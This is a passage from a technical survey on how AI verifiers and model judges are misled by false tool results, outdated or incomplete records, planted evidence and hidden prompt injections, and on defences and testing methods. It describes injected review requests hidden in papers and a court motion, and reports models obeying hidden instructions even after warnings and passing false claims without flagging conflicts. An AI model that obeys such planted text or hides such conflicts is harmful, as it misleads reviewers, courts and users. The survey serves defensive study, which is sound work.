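$$A = \big[P(\text{safe} \mid \text{false assurance}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{true notes})\big] - \big[P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{false alarm}) - P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{true notes})\big]$$

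If models followed both kinds equally, $A$ would be zero. Across the seven new models, the first bracket averaged 0.11 and the second −0.06. $A$ was 0.16 after rounding, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24.

The difference seems to depend on whether the model checks the notes against the code. Deepseek-chat disputed 80 per cent of the false alarms but only 28 per cent of the false assurances. When a separate prompt asked it to check every note against the code, it refuted false assurances almost as often as false alarms (76 and 79 per cent of claims, respectively). So it could usually tell that an assurance was false, but it often did not check during the audit. Qwen-plus was an exception and disputed false assurances more often than false alarms.

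These figures may somewhat overstate the harm from false assurances, because replacing the true notes on a flawed function also removes a hint about the missing check. For deepseek-chat, true notes raised detection by about 6 points over no notes, although that gain was not statistically significant.

A document verifier also receives assurances, such as the line "Searched the FULL text" that Jeffries found in the archive assistant, or a delegated reader's report that no later page revises a figure. Annual reports are very different from C code, so the asymmetry seen in security audits may be weaker or stronger there. But a verifier stops searching when it gets a reassuring result, so it makes sense to check those results first.

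### When the record has a gap

A tool's answer can mislead by omission even if every entry in the underlying record is correct. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, the study of replaced citations described earlier, used internet technical standards, whose publisher keeps an exact index of which document replaced which.

To test whether judges check that a cited standard is still in force, the researchers built four kinds of answer around 48 cases in which a standard was replaced. Each question asked which document specified a certain subject on a certain date.

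- A faulty answer cites the old standard on a date after its replacement.
- A control cites the new standard on the same date, which is correct.
- A date control cites the old standard on a date before its replacement existed, which is also correct.
- A decoy cites an old standard that a newer one has updated but not replaced. It is still in force, so this answer is correct too.

A judge that objects to every old document catches all the faulty answers but fails the date controls. A judge that objects whenever a newer document on the same subject exists fails the decoys. In a pilot, the date controls showed that Qwen 2.5 32B was flagging old citations whatever the date in question. It caught 42 of the 48 faulty answers, about as many as much stronger models, but also rejected 43 of the 48 date controls.

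The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without the sentences that state the replacement. In most conditions they also saw a line from an amendment record. The researchers deleted half of the 48 replacements from that record, so it listed the old standard as in force for 24 faulty answers. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught, counting only findings that gave the right reason. The number in brackets shows how many of the 48 decoys the judge wrongly flagged.

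| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 (6) | 1 (0) | 6 (0) | 18 (4) | 22 (6) |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 (8) | 9 (0) | 10 (0) | 24 (10) | 23 (8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 (9) | 9 (4) | 11 (5) | 17 (9) | 17 (7) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 (6) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 2 (1) | 5 (1) |

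All four judges also did worse with the record after a second random set of deletions, half of which were also in the first set. Gemini fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5 from 24 to 10, Claude from 19 to 12 and Gemma from 17 to 0.

The statement "No replacement recorded" was true, but it led the judges to catch few of the errors they had been missing. They took the lack of a recorded replacement as evidence that nothing had changed. The section on long documents uses a formula to caution against this inference from an empty search. In all 23 of its misses under the "in force" line, Gemini passed the answer without reporting any finding. When the researchers added a way to report that the record and the texts disagreed, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 items, but no other judge used it on more than three.

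Calling the record an unverified note, or warning that it was incomplete, brought three of the judges back to about their text-only level. Claude's recovery was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, because it had lost only eight catches. False alarms on decoys also returned, even though the record was right about every decoy. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, instead of weighing the two case by case.

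The judges' verdicts were arguably reasonable, because nothing in the main condition indicated that the record had gaps. With a complete record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faulty answers and raised fewer false alarms. But a plain lookup performs equally well, so the judges added almost nothing to their tool. A builder can test whether a verifier adds anything by deleting some entries from the record and checking whether the verifier detects the gaps.

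The test is small and covers one collection. In 33 of the 48 replacements, the old and new titles were nearly identical, which made the replacement easy to guess from the texts. Contract amendments often look nothing like the contracts they amend, so judges that see only the texts would probably catch fewer of them.

A dataset's reference answers can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examines 26 answers that were wrong according to the reference answers but correct according to human annotators. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that received retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Across 624 answers, judging by the references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. Matching a reference is therefore good evidence that an answer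 is right, but failing to match is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

### Documents that used to be right

Outdated evidence is hard to spot because the source is often official and was once correct. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. A legal guide from 2020 would still support a claim that the doctrine applies.

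In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 such reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly by itself, then asked them again with one piece of outdated guidance added. With a neutral heading and no further instruction, the old guidance overturned 37 per cent of the correct answers from a Qwen model and 30 per cent from a Llama model. An instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge raised these figures to 75 and 66 per cent. The old guidance also overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers, presumably under the same instruction.

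The higher figures are less surprising given the instruction, but builders do write such instructions, usually to stop a model from answering from memory. The "documents" were also only a line or two long, with a year and a recommendation. A real guideline would contain more clues to its age and probably more reasons to believe it.

Models followed matching up-to-date guidance 97 to 100 per cent of the time, so they could use evidence but did not distinguish current evidence from old. Ahmed and colleagues then tested 50 reversals with known dates, keeping the old guidance and the question the same and varying only the date the question was asked. A model that used the dates correctly would follow the guidance before the change and drop it afterwards. With dates alone, the models changed their answers only a little. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B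 switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a small table. The smaller versions of both models improved less.

A tool return should therefore include the period for which a document applies as well as its publication date. "Published 2019, withdrawn March 2024" is much more useful than "published 2019". Someone has to know about the withdrawal, though, and if that information comes from an amendment record with gaps, the same problem arises as with replaced standards.

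Another option is to rank newer documents higher before the model sees them. When each search result contained one current and two outdated documents, this lowered the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points if the dates were correct. Without dates the gain was small, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top. Ranking by date would not help with the annual report, which contains both the old and corrected totals.

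### Judges that ignore the reference answer

Some judges have the opposite fault. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. It then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. A judge that follows its instructions should accept candidates that match the wrong reference and reject the true answer.

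Many judges did not follow the reference when it was replaced with a false one. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent when the new reference was a random answer of the same type. A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50 per cent. The largest losses came from judges rejecting candidates that matched the false reference. Llama-3.3-70B dropped to 36.2 per cent, so it must also have accepted some answers that contradicted the reference. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any dataset.

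Several results suggest that the judges relied on memory. Accuracy hardly changed when the replacement reference matched what the judge already believed. Judges ignored the reference more often for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. They also usually ignored random replacements more often than plausible ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell 22 points with plausible replacements and 49 points with random ones.

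These findings conflict less with the tool studies than they appear to. In the search test by Yang and colleagues, models also resisted implausible answers, and they adopted false ones more often for fast-changing facts (77 per cent) than for facts that never change (60 per cent). The remaining differences may come from how much support the false answer has. A bare reference of one or two words gives no reason to believe it, whereas rewritten search results look like several sources that agree. This explanation is only a guess, since no study has compared the two forms on the same questions and models.

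Ignoring the reference may or may not be an error, again depending on whether the verifier is judging truth or support. A verifier judging truth is right to reject a false answer even when a false reference supports it. But a verifier checking support could wrongly reject a correct summary of the annual report because it relies on memorized figures from last year.

### When trusting the tool makes sense

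Tools exist to supply what a model lacks, so a high adoption rate does not by itself show bad judgement. Suppose the tool is right with probability $t$, the model's memory is right with probability $m$, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, they can't both be right, and the odds that the tool is the one to believe are

$$\frac{t(1-m)}{m(1-t)}$$

The models answered about 55% of the search questions correctly from memory. With $m = 0.55$ and $t = 0.9$, the tool is 7.4 times as likely to be right as memory. If $m$ is instead 0.97, as for a fact like Laika's flight, memory is 3.6 times as likely to be right as the tool. On this simple model, the verifier should accept the tool's answer whenever $t$ is greater than $m$ for that kind of claim.

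Researchers measure the override rate on items that the model got right, but the model doesn't have that information when it answers. If all it has to go on is an accuracy of about half on similar questions, following a usually reliable search engine is sensible, even though the model loses some correct answers when the engine is wrong. This stops being sensible when the model has good grounds for confidence in a particular answer, or when the search result is absurd. Whether or not following the engine is sensible, failing to mention a conflict between its result and the model's own answer is hard to defend.

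One result suggests that models do not weigh the odds this way. Yang and colleagues gave six models false arithmetic results. The models adopted 1.8 per cent of them when they were presented as information from the user, but 40.2 per cent when the same results came from the code tool, so they were evidently able to reject the numbers. The tool prompt also instructed them to use the tool, which may have discouraged them from doing the sum themselves. For search results, the source made little difference (77 against 75 per cent).

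When a claim matches the verifier's memory but disagrees with the tool's answer, the match may be only weak evidence that the tool is wrong, because the model that wrote the claim may have learned from much the same training data as the verifier. A second source that doesn't depend on the first tool would provide stronger evidence.

### Prompts, labels and training

The easiest remedy is to give the model an instruction. Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models. The table shows the share of false tool answers that the models adopted, with their accuracy on correct tool answers in brackets.

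| Instruction | Web search | Delegated reader | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| Compare returns with what you know | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
| Check conflicts with further tool calls | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

Telling the models to compare a tool's answers with what they remembered reduced adoption of false answers most for search and for the delegated reader, but it also made the models doubt correct answers. Telling them to check answers with further tool calls caused almost no such doubt. This might work better in real searches than in this test, where every further search returned the same false answer. Under every instruction, the models still adopted at least two thirds of the false search answers.

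A judge that relies on memory can also be misled by its own errors. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) has a judge answer the question first and then compare the candidate answer with its own. This improved judgments when the judge's answer was right but made them worse when it was wrong, because the judge then compared correct candidates with a wrong answer.

Reliability labels on search results helped a little. A label of "Low" reduced adoption from 75.4 to 70.3 per cent, while "High" lowered it only to 74.9. The labels came with an instruction to take them into account, and even naming Reuters as the source lowered adoption by about 3 points, so some of the effect probably comes from the instruction. The 4.6-point difference between "Low" and "High" is a fairer estimate of the label's own effect. Labelling also requires someone to know which results are unreliable.

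Training did not work much better. The method that worked most consistently trained models on pairs of replies to a false return and rewarded the reply that did not adopt it. It reduced adoption of false returns by 1 to 5 points in three models, but slightly lowered accuracy when returns were correct.

An instruction to ignore a piece of information may fail altogether. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a test in which judges graded answers from 0 to 5 after seeing a random number below 4 presented as an earlier score. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* reports that the judges' scores moved towards that number and that a warning did not reduce the overall effect. The warning about the incomplete amendment record worked much better. It named a specific defect, and the judges had other evidence they could use. Either difference could explain the better result.

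Stronger instructions also only partly corrected the opposite fault. Lee and colleagues found that such instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ with random references from 49 to 34 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the loss to 66, apparently because the model used the extra reasoning to argue from memory.

### Checking tool claims separately

Liu and Gao tested eight ways of presenting the analyser's notes. Rewording each assurance as a claim still to be verified raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 64 to 82 per cent. On 192 new pairs of functions, the gain shrank to about 8 points and was no longer statistically significant. They had chosen this wording because it did best on the first set, so part of its success there was luck. The same can happen with thresholds chosen for their coverage on the calibration examples.

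Printing the source line next to each note did not help, even when the line plainly contradicted the note. Removing all assurances did not help either, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

Liu and Gao then developed further methods on one set of functions and tested only the best one, once, on another set. In this method, a separate model call checks every note against the code, and the auditing model receives the confirmed notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicts. Detection under false assurances rose from 54 to 66 per cent for deepseek-chat, with no loss when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, it rose from 78 to 84 per cent, and detection with true notes fell by 5 points, but neither change was significant. In development, showing the refuted claims worked better than silently removing them (13 points against 6).

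The method doubles the number of model calls. Most of the models already check warnings, so a builder could save money by using the separate call only for assurances that decide a verdict, though this version is untested. Using the call on warnings could also do harm, because it wrongly refuted 45 per cent of the true warnings, compared with only 2 per cent of the true assurances.

The model also has to check the tool's result. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave 31 mathematics problems to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and falsified at most one tool result per problem. The table shows the share of correct answers when the model received a false result.

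| Policy | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Compulsory second look before the final answer | 100% | 100% |
| Optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Optional check by a different calculation | 79.3% | 84.6% |

The optional checks had little effect because the models seldom used them. The models called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 trials and the alternative calculation in 19 of 55. When they called one, the final answer was almost always right. The compulsory second look led each model to distrust one correct tool result in 31 problems, but it changed no final answers.

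A perfect score on 31 problems that a model can solve without a tool is weak evidence of how it would handle a 214-page report. The software also falsified only one result per problem, so a model could get the true value by repeating the call, as happened in 11 of the 55 trials that required a second look.

Tao and Yin compared agents told to verify with agents that simply ran the task again without seeing the first attempt. When the tool returned only one false result, rerunning the task was already a strong remedy, so some of the apparent benefit of verification may come from trying again. When the tool kept returning false results, agents still adopted wrong answers after checking. A second query to an incomplete register will also miss the same entries. A verifier should therefore check important claims against the original page or a source that someone else compiled.

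## Documents and images altered to mislead the verifier

The false returns described so far came from accidents and from outdated or incomplete records. Someone who tampers with evidence chooses a falsehood to influence the verdict, and can revise it if it fails. A verifier's accuracy on ordinary documents is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on altered ones. Suppose a filter catches 95 per cent of altered documents. If someone can submit 20 altered versions and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent.

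Tampering takes three main forms:

- Planted evidence is false content placed where a search will find it, such as web pages with invented emissions figures for the company.
- Prompt injection puts instructions to the model in a document, often hidden from human readers.
- A misleading image contains text or detail that the model reads differently from a person, such as a label too faint for people to notice.

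### Hidden instructions in papers and court filings

The best-documented cases are scientific papers, which some reviewers pass to a language model. In 2025, reporters found hidden requests for positive reviews in 17 preprints from 14 institutions (Jones, *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers*, 2026). *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 such papers. In October 2026, a Taylor & Francis journal published an article that contained the words "avoid mentioning any negative aspects". The publisher retracted it in November for breaching editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

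Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a preprint with a figure that contained a request for a good review, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar who looks for such prompts, found it by searching the PDF for the word "Ignore". *prompt injection*, a collection of Techdirt posts by Masnick and Moody, covers a Connecticut plaintiff who hid white text in a July 2026 court motion, telling any AI model to agree with the filing. The judge noticed and ordered the plaintiff to explain why the court should not impose sanctions.

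The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) called such prompts scientific misconduct in a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025). It compared using them to offering a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer is not supposed to accept it. For 2026, ICML banned prompt injection by authors and announced it would run detectors.

The organisers also hid instructions of their own in submissions, to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews and that the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by the reviewers responsible. A ban on models doesn't remove the risk. In a survey reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026), 22.5 per cent of respondents under the no-model policy admitted using a model.

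### How far hidden text moves a judgement

In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether to accept or reject 180 medical manuscripts. They then added hidden requests for the opposite decision. In a third run, they also told the models to disregard and report any recommendation inside the manuscript.

| Model | Decision changed, no warning | Decision changed, with warning | Noticed the text when warned |
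|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% |

Overall, the warning reduced changed decisions only from 84.4 to 76.8 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3 often reported the hidden text and followed it anyway. But the hidden text asked for rejection in most cases, because the models had initially accepted the manuscript in 643 of 720. In the other 77, it asked for acceptance, as a dishonest author's would, and the warning reduced changed decisions from 75 to 40 per cent. The warning may be more useful than the overall figures suggest, but 77 cases is a small sample. The researchers also didn't repeat the reviews without hidden text, so some decisions may have changed by chance.

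Hidden text can also make a model miss flaws. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) tested three small, older models on versions of one urology paper. Hidden praise raised the acceptance rate from zero to nearly 100 per cent, and the share of reviews that found every deliberate flaw fell from 18.9 to 8.5 per cent.

Newer models vary widely in how well they resist hidden instructions. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 machine-learning papers. Among the papers that each model had scored below 8 out of 10, a hidden instruction raised the score of 76 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash and 9.5 per cent with GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026, did no better than Gemini 3 Flash, so a builder can't assume that a recent model is resistant. All three studies measured overall judgements of a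 paper. A verdict on one narrow claim may be harder to shift, but none of the studies tested that.

### Treating document text as data

Instructions and evidence share one context window, so developers often put markers around retrieved text, label it as untrusted and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these measures as useful but not a hard security boundary, which fits the modest effect of the warning to the medical reviewers.

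A separate detector can check the text for instructions before the verifier reads it. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) tested such a detector with a GPT-4o-mini agent, against attacks that adapted to the defence. After training on reworded attacks, the detector could keep the attackers' success rate below 10 per cent on the AgentDojo benchmark with almost no loss of useful work. On a set of GitHub tasks, the same training caused a significant loss of useful work and only a modest drop in successful attacks. Document verifiers could have a similar problem, because contracts and medical guidelines are full of legitimate instructions, and a false alarm could remove evidence the verifier needs.

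Labels and detectors don't stop flattering prose or false statements that contain no instructions. Gal (2026) reports in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that rewording only a paper's abstract, without changing the scientific content, improved its AI review in about 38 per cent of attempts, and in over half of those where the model had first recommended rejection. Checking specific claims against evidence should be less vulnerable to such rewording than asking for an overall score.

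### Separating the reader from the decider

A stricter design limits what can pass from the document to the verdict. One model reads the untrusted page and fills in fixed fields, and a second model decides without seeing the page. For the emissions claim, the fields might be a year, a number, a unit and a locator. Software can reject anything else, so an instruction to approve the company's figures can't reach the second model through a number field. The first model should also have no search tools, because injected text could direct its searches.

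The survey of vulnerabilities lists such structured formats as a possible approach, but none of the studies of AI reviewers above tested them, so their effect on verdicts is unknown. They also require at least one extra model call.

Even with this design, injected text could make the reader return 410,000 tonnes instead of 440,000. Software could check the number against the page, as Sauron does with exact values, but only if the page's text is reliable. A field for quotations could carry an injected instruction to the second model, but without that field the second model would not see the explanation in the footnote on page 188.

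### Comparing the visible page with its text

Software can look for hidden text, which is present in the file but not visible on the page. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that does this in three steps.

1. It extracts the document's text and looks for passages that resemble known instructions to a model.
2. For each suspicious passage, it makes a picture of that part of the page and runs OCR on it.
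3. It raises an alarm if the suspicious words are in the extracted text but not in the picture.

PhantomLint found the hidden instructions in all 26 of Murray's test documents, which covered nine ways of hiding text. On real documents, its false-alarm rate was about 0.092 per cent. It also found hidden prompts in real CVs, theses and preprints. The tool saves computation by running OCR only on suspicious passages, but it can miss an instruction that doesn't resemble the phrases on its list.

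A filter that receives only the extracted text can't make this comparison. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, built 29,322 test PDFs and found that PromptGuard, a text-based detector, missed most of the hidden instructions. Their own detector, which also uses the PDF's structure, reached an F1 of 0.960. It classified 95.9 per cent of files correctly in a test with equal numbers of altered and clean files. If its errors were split evenly between the two kinds, it would wrongly flag about 41 of every 1,000 clean files, compared with about one for PhantomLint. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different documents. The CrackedPDFs files were one-page documents made from 14 templates, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian caution that their result doesn't show broad robustness in real use.

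Finding hidden text in a document doesn't show who added it or why. ICML's organisers put hidden instructions in every submission, so a file can contain hidden text even when its author did nothing wrong. A verifier should report the hidden passage to a person and not use it as evidence.

Comparing a page with its extracted text doesn't catch false statements that are visible on the page, and it offers little protection against altered images. Brown could search for the instruction in the preprint's figure because the instruction was a text box. Words in an image's pixels don't appear in the extracted text, so there is nothing to compare. The verifier can run OCR on images separately and treat the result as untrusted, but that wouldn't reveal a redrawn bar in the chart on page 131. Comparing the chart with the company's data table or another copy of the report might reveal the change.

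Tests of altered images also need the original images as a baseline. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that adding papers' unaltered figures raised Qwen2.5-VL's review scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points. Comparing altered figures with text alone would therefore overstate the effect of the alteration.

### Planted evidence and filters

In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) added false but fluent sentences to the evidence collections of two fact-checking datasets. The sentences made up 3.1 and 7.4 per cent of the collections but up to 35 per cent of the search results. In the worst case, the verifier's F1 fell by 47 per cent of its original value.

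The experiment differs from a live attack on a language-model verifier because the verifier was a small classifier and the false sentences were only in its training evidence. The results therefore show how planted evidence can damage a verifier during training, but not how a trained verifier would respond to such evidence in a search.

*ADMIT* (2025) tested language models directly. Planted passages succeeded least often when the model was right both from memory and with clean evidence, and most often when it would have returned "not enough evidence" both times, so obscure claims seem to be the most exposed. Retrieving a planted passage didn't always lead to a wrong verdict. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B accepted a planted report, while GPT-4o and o1-mini mentioned it but followed the genuine evidence that sea levels are rising.

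Qazi and colleagues also compared three filters that remove suspicious search results. Their own, GLAD, takes the top 20 sentences and keeps ten. It first measures how much each sentence differs in meaning from the others:

$$S_i = 1 - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

Here $k$ is the number of sentences, $v_i$ is the embedding of sentence $i$, and the cosine is close to 1 when two embeddings are similar. GLAD combines this score with a measure of how unusual the sentence's vocabulary is. The table shows the verifier's F1 and, in brackets, the share of planted sentences each filter removed. Nomic and Qwen are the embedding models used for the search.

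| Dataset and search model | Clean | Planted, no filter | RAGDefender | TrustRAG | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.507 (27%) | 0.545 (68%) | 0.570 (85%) |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.533 (29%) | 0.563 (72%) | 0.563 (86%) |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.151 (35%) | 0.201 (55%) | 0.236 (72%) |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.137 (38%) | 0.226 (54%) | 0.239 (70%) |

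GLAD had the best or joint best score in every row. On clean collections it changed F1 by at most 0.012, less than the variation between runs. Its removal rates are less impressive than they look, because discarding ten of the 20 sentences at random would remove half of the planted ones. The attack also wasn't designed to evade GLAD, and Qazi and colleagues think the most pressing next step is to test it against an attacker who knows the filter.

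This kind of filter assumes that most of the results are genuine. If most were planted sentences, the genuine ones would look unusual. A lone correction could also look unusual, so if a search of the annual report returned several passages repeating 470,000 tonnes, the filter might discard the footnote that corrects that figure.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) combines the retrieved passages in a way that provably limits how far planted passages can shift the result. It is designed mainly for planted text, so it would have to be paired with a defence against prompt injection.

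### Counting sources by origin

Agreement between passages is weak evidence if they have the same origin. In one example from Qazi and colleagues, the true claim was that Amazon had asked the public for donations to cover contractors' sick leave. The planted sentences contradicted it by citing company statements, a labour organisation's report and internal audits, but one language model had written all the sentences.

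A verifier should open the sources a passage cites, and count as one source any passages that copy one another or rely on the same report. If each source is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the chance that three independent sources are all wrong is $0.1^3$, or 0.1 per cent. For three copies of one source, it is still 10 per cent.

This calculation covers ordinary errors. It fails if one person controls all three sources, and that control may be hard to discover. Tracing claims to their origins also takes more searches, and some claims have only one origin. If only the company measures its emissions, the verdict should state that the support comes from the company alone.

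### Controlling where the evidence comes from

A builder can restrict searches to a saved collection or a list of trusted publishers. This keeps out most newly planted pages, but it also excludes true evidence that is new or published elsewhere. Trusted collections can still contain altered material. Qazi and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could put malicious content into widely used datasets, including Wikipedia snapshots, for under \$60. The retracted Taylor & Francis article had been through a journal's publication process.

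The party under evaluation also shouldn't be the only source of evidence. If a company sends a PDF of its annual report, the verifier can fetch the copy filed with a regulator and compare the two. Such a comparison can help in cases like Brown's, where the journal version of the preprint didn't contain the hidden text box.

Sometimes the verifier has to judge a party's own document, as in peer review or a court case, and only outside evidence can show whether the document's claims are true. Comparing a company's annual report with the official copy would expose a forged chart, but the official copy would repeat any false meter readings the company had given the regulator.

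## Testing a verifier and correcting the scores it produces

A "supported" verdict looks the same whether the chart used as evidence is genuine, forged or misread. To learn how often a verifier is wrong, a builder has to run it on claims whose correct verdicts are known.

### Building the test set

The test claims should come from the verifier's real work, in roughly their usual proportions, because a test made of clean prose doesn't measure how well the verifier reads charts. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) took 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Three annotators judged each claim against the same stored web pages, as of a recorded date, at a cost of about \$7.50 per claim. Two more people relabelled 50 of the claims, and all the labels matched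 on 94 per cent of those. Even careful labels are therefore in doubt for a few per cent of claims, and a test can't reliably measure error rates much smaller than that.

The annotators also marked whether each claim answered the question directly or only added background. All six models in the study did worse on the direct answers. When the models had the right page, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6 per cent. On direct answers, its accuracy was 67.0 per cent, compared with 70.7 per cent for GPT-5.1.

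The claims a verifier checks in real use may include too few false ones to test detection. If 2 per cent are false, 1,000 labelled claims contain only 20 false ones. The usual solution is to copy a correct claim, change one detail to plant an error, and keep the original as a control. For the annual report, "emissions fell 12 per cent" could be the control and "emissions fell 21 per cent" the planted error. If the verifier rejects both, its rejection of the second is little evidence that it detected the error. The tests of Sauron and of outdated citations both used matched controls for this reason.

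Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, made such pairs from recordings of people using computers. Annotators wrote two similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one, and the researchers swapped the instructions to create failures. In one failure, the instruction is to draw a triangle in a logo, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon. The researchers also reviewed the supposedly correct recordings and dropped 327 of 850 because they couldn't resolve doubts about them. A builder who skips this review will count some of the verifier's correct rejections as false alarms.

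Lù and colleagues then hid the instructions from one judge, Qwen 3.6 27B. It called about 99 per cent of the recordings successful, whether matched or swapped, so it could not identify the failures from the recordings alone. A builder can run a similar check on a document verifier by withholding the document. If the verifier still rejects more planted errors than controls, it is recognising the errors from memory or from their wording, and the test will overstate how well it checks evidence.

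Planted errors test a verifier only on the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Varying their severity also helps. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes a test with graded levels of error, in which a good factuality score should fall as the level rises. Scores from language-model judges generally tracked the levels less closely than scores from the other methods.

### Scoring the reason as well as the verdict

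A verifier can reject a planted error for the wrong reason. If emissions fell 12 per cent and the planted claim says 21 per cent, a verifier that reads only the outdated table on page 9 correctly returns "refuted", but it would also reject the true figure. The test should therefore record where the evidence should be found and the expected reason for the verdict, and count the error as fully caught only if the verifier's answer matches both.

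AgentHorizon also asks the judge what kind of mistake it found and scores that answer separately from the verdict. GPT-5.5 rejected 90 per cent of the failures in the harder of the benchmark's two test sets. But across the whole benchmark, it both rejected the recording and named the right kind of mistake in only 24 per cent of cases with a harmful side effect, such as a message posted to the wrong channel. No other judge exceeded 13 per cent on this measure. The categories overlap somewhat, so in some cases a judge may have found the right event but chosen the wrong category.

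Testers also need to compare a verifier's verdicts with human labels item by item. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior et al., 2025) compared 54 judges with three annotators on 1,994 answers, some of them about PDFs with charts and tables. The scores of 36 judges correlated strongly with the human scores, but only 27 of those judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, or better. Correlation doesn't detect constant bias, so a judge that marks every answer 0.3 points too low could have a correlation of 0.95 and still agree poorly with people on the actual scores.

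### Testing each stage separately

An overall score doesn't show whether a verifier failed to find the evidence, misread it or drew the wrong conclusion. Niwa and colleagues separated some of these failures by giving models the same claims with different evidence. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three verdict labels, for four of the six models.

| Evidence supplied | Llama-3.1-Swallow | LLM-jp-4 | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
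|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.444 | 0.485 | 0.549 | 0.600 |
| The deciding passage | 0.691 | 0.752 | 0.770 | 0.753 |
| A long extract from the right page | 0.569 | 0.670 | 0.701 | 0.718 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.458 | 0.624 | 0.700 | 0.705 |

All six models scored within 0.08 of each other when they were given the deciding passage, but the range grew to 0.25 when they had to pick it out from several pages. A test that supplies the passage would therefore make these models look nearly interchangeable. Even the last row overstates their performance, because the extracts always included the deciding passage when there was one, which removed the risk of a search missing it.

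The text around a claim also affects the verdict. Given the deciding passage, LLM-jp-4 labelled 54 per cent of claims "supported". This rose to 93 per cent when it also saw the question and the full answer that the claim came from, despite an instruction to judge only the claim. A stage test should use the same input that the verifier will receive in practice.

### From stage errors to flagged claims

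Suppose tests of a verifier give these results for false claims: it finds the right page 90 per cent of the time, reads it correctly 95 per cent of the time and judges it correctly 96 per cent of the time. If the stages fail independently, and any failure lets the claim through, the share of false claims that it catches is

$$0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.96 \approx 0.82$$

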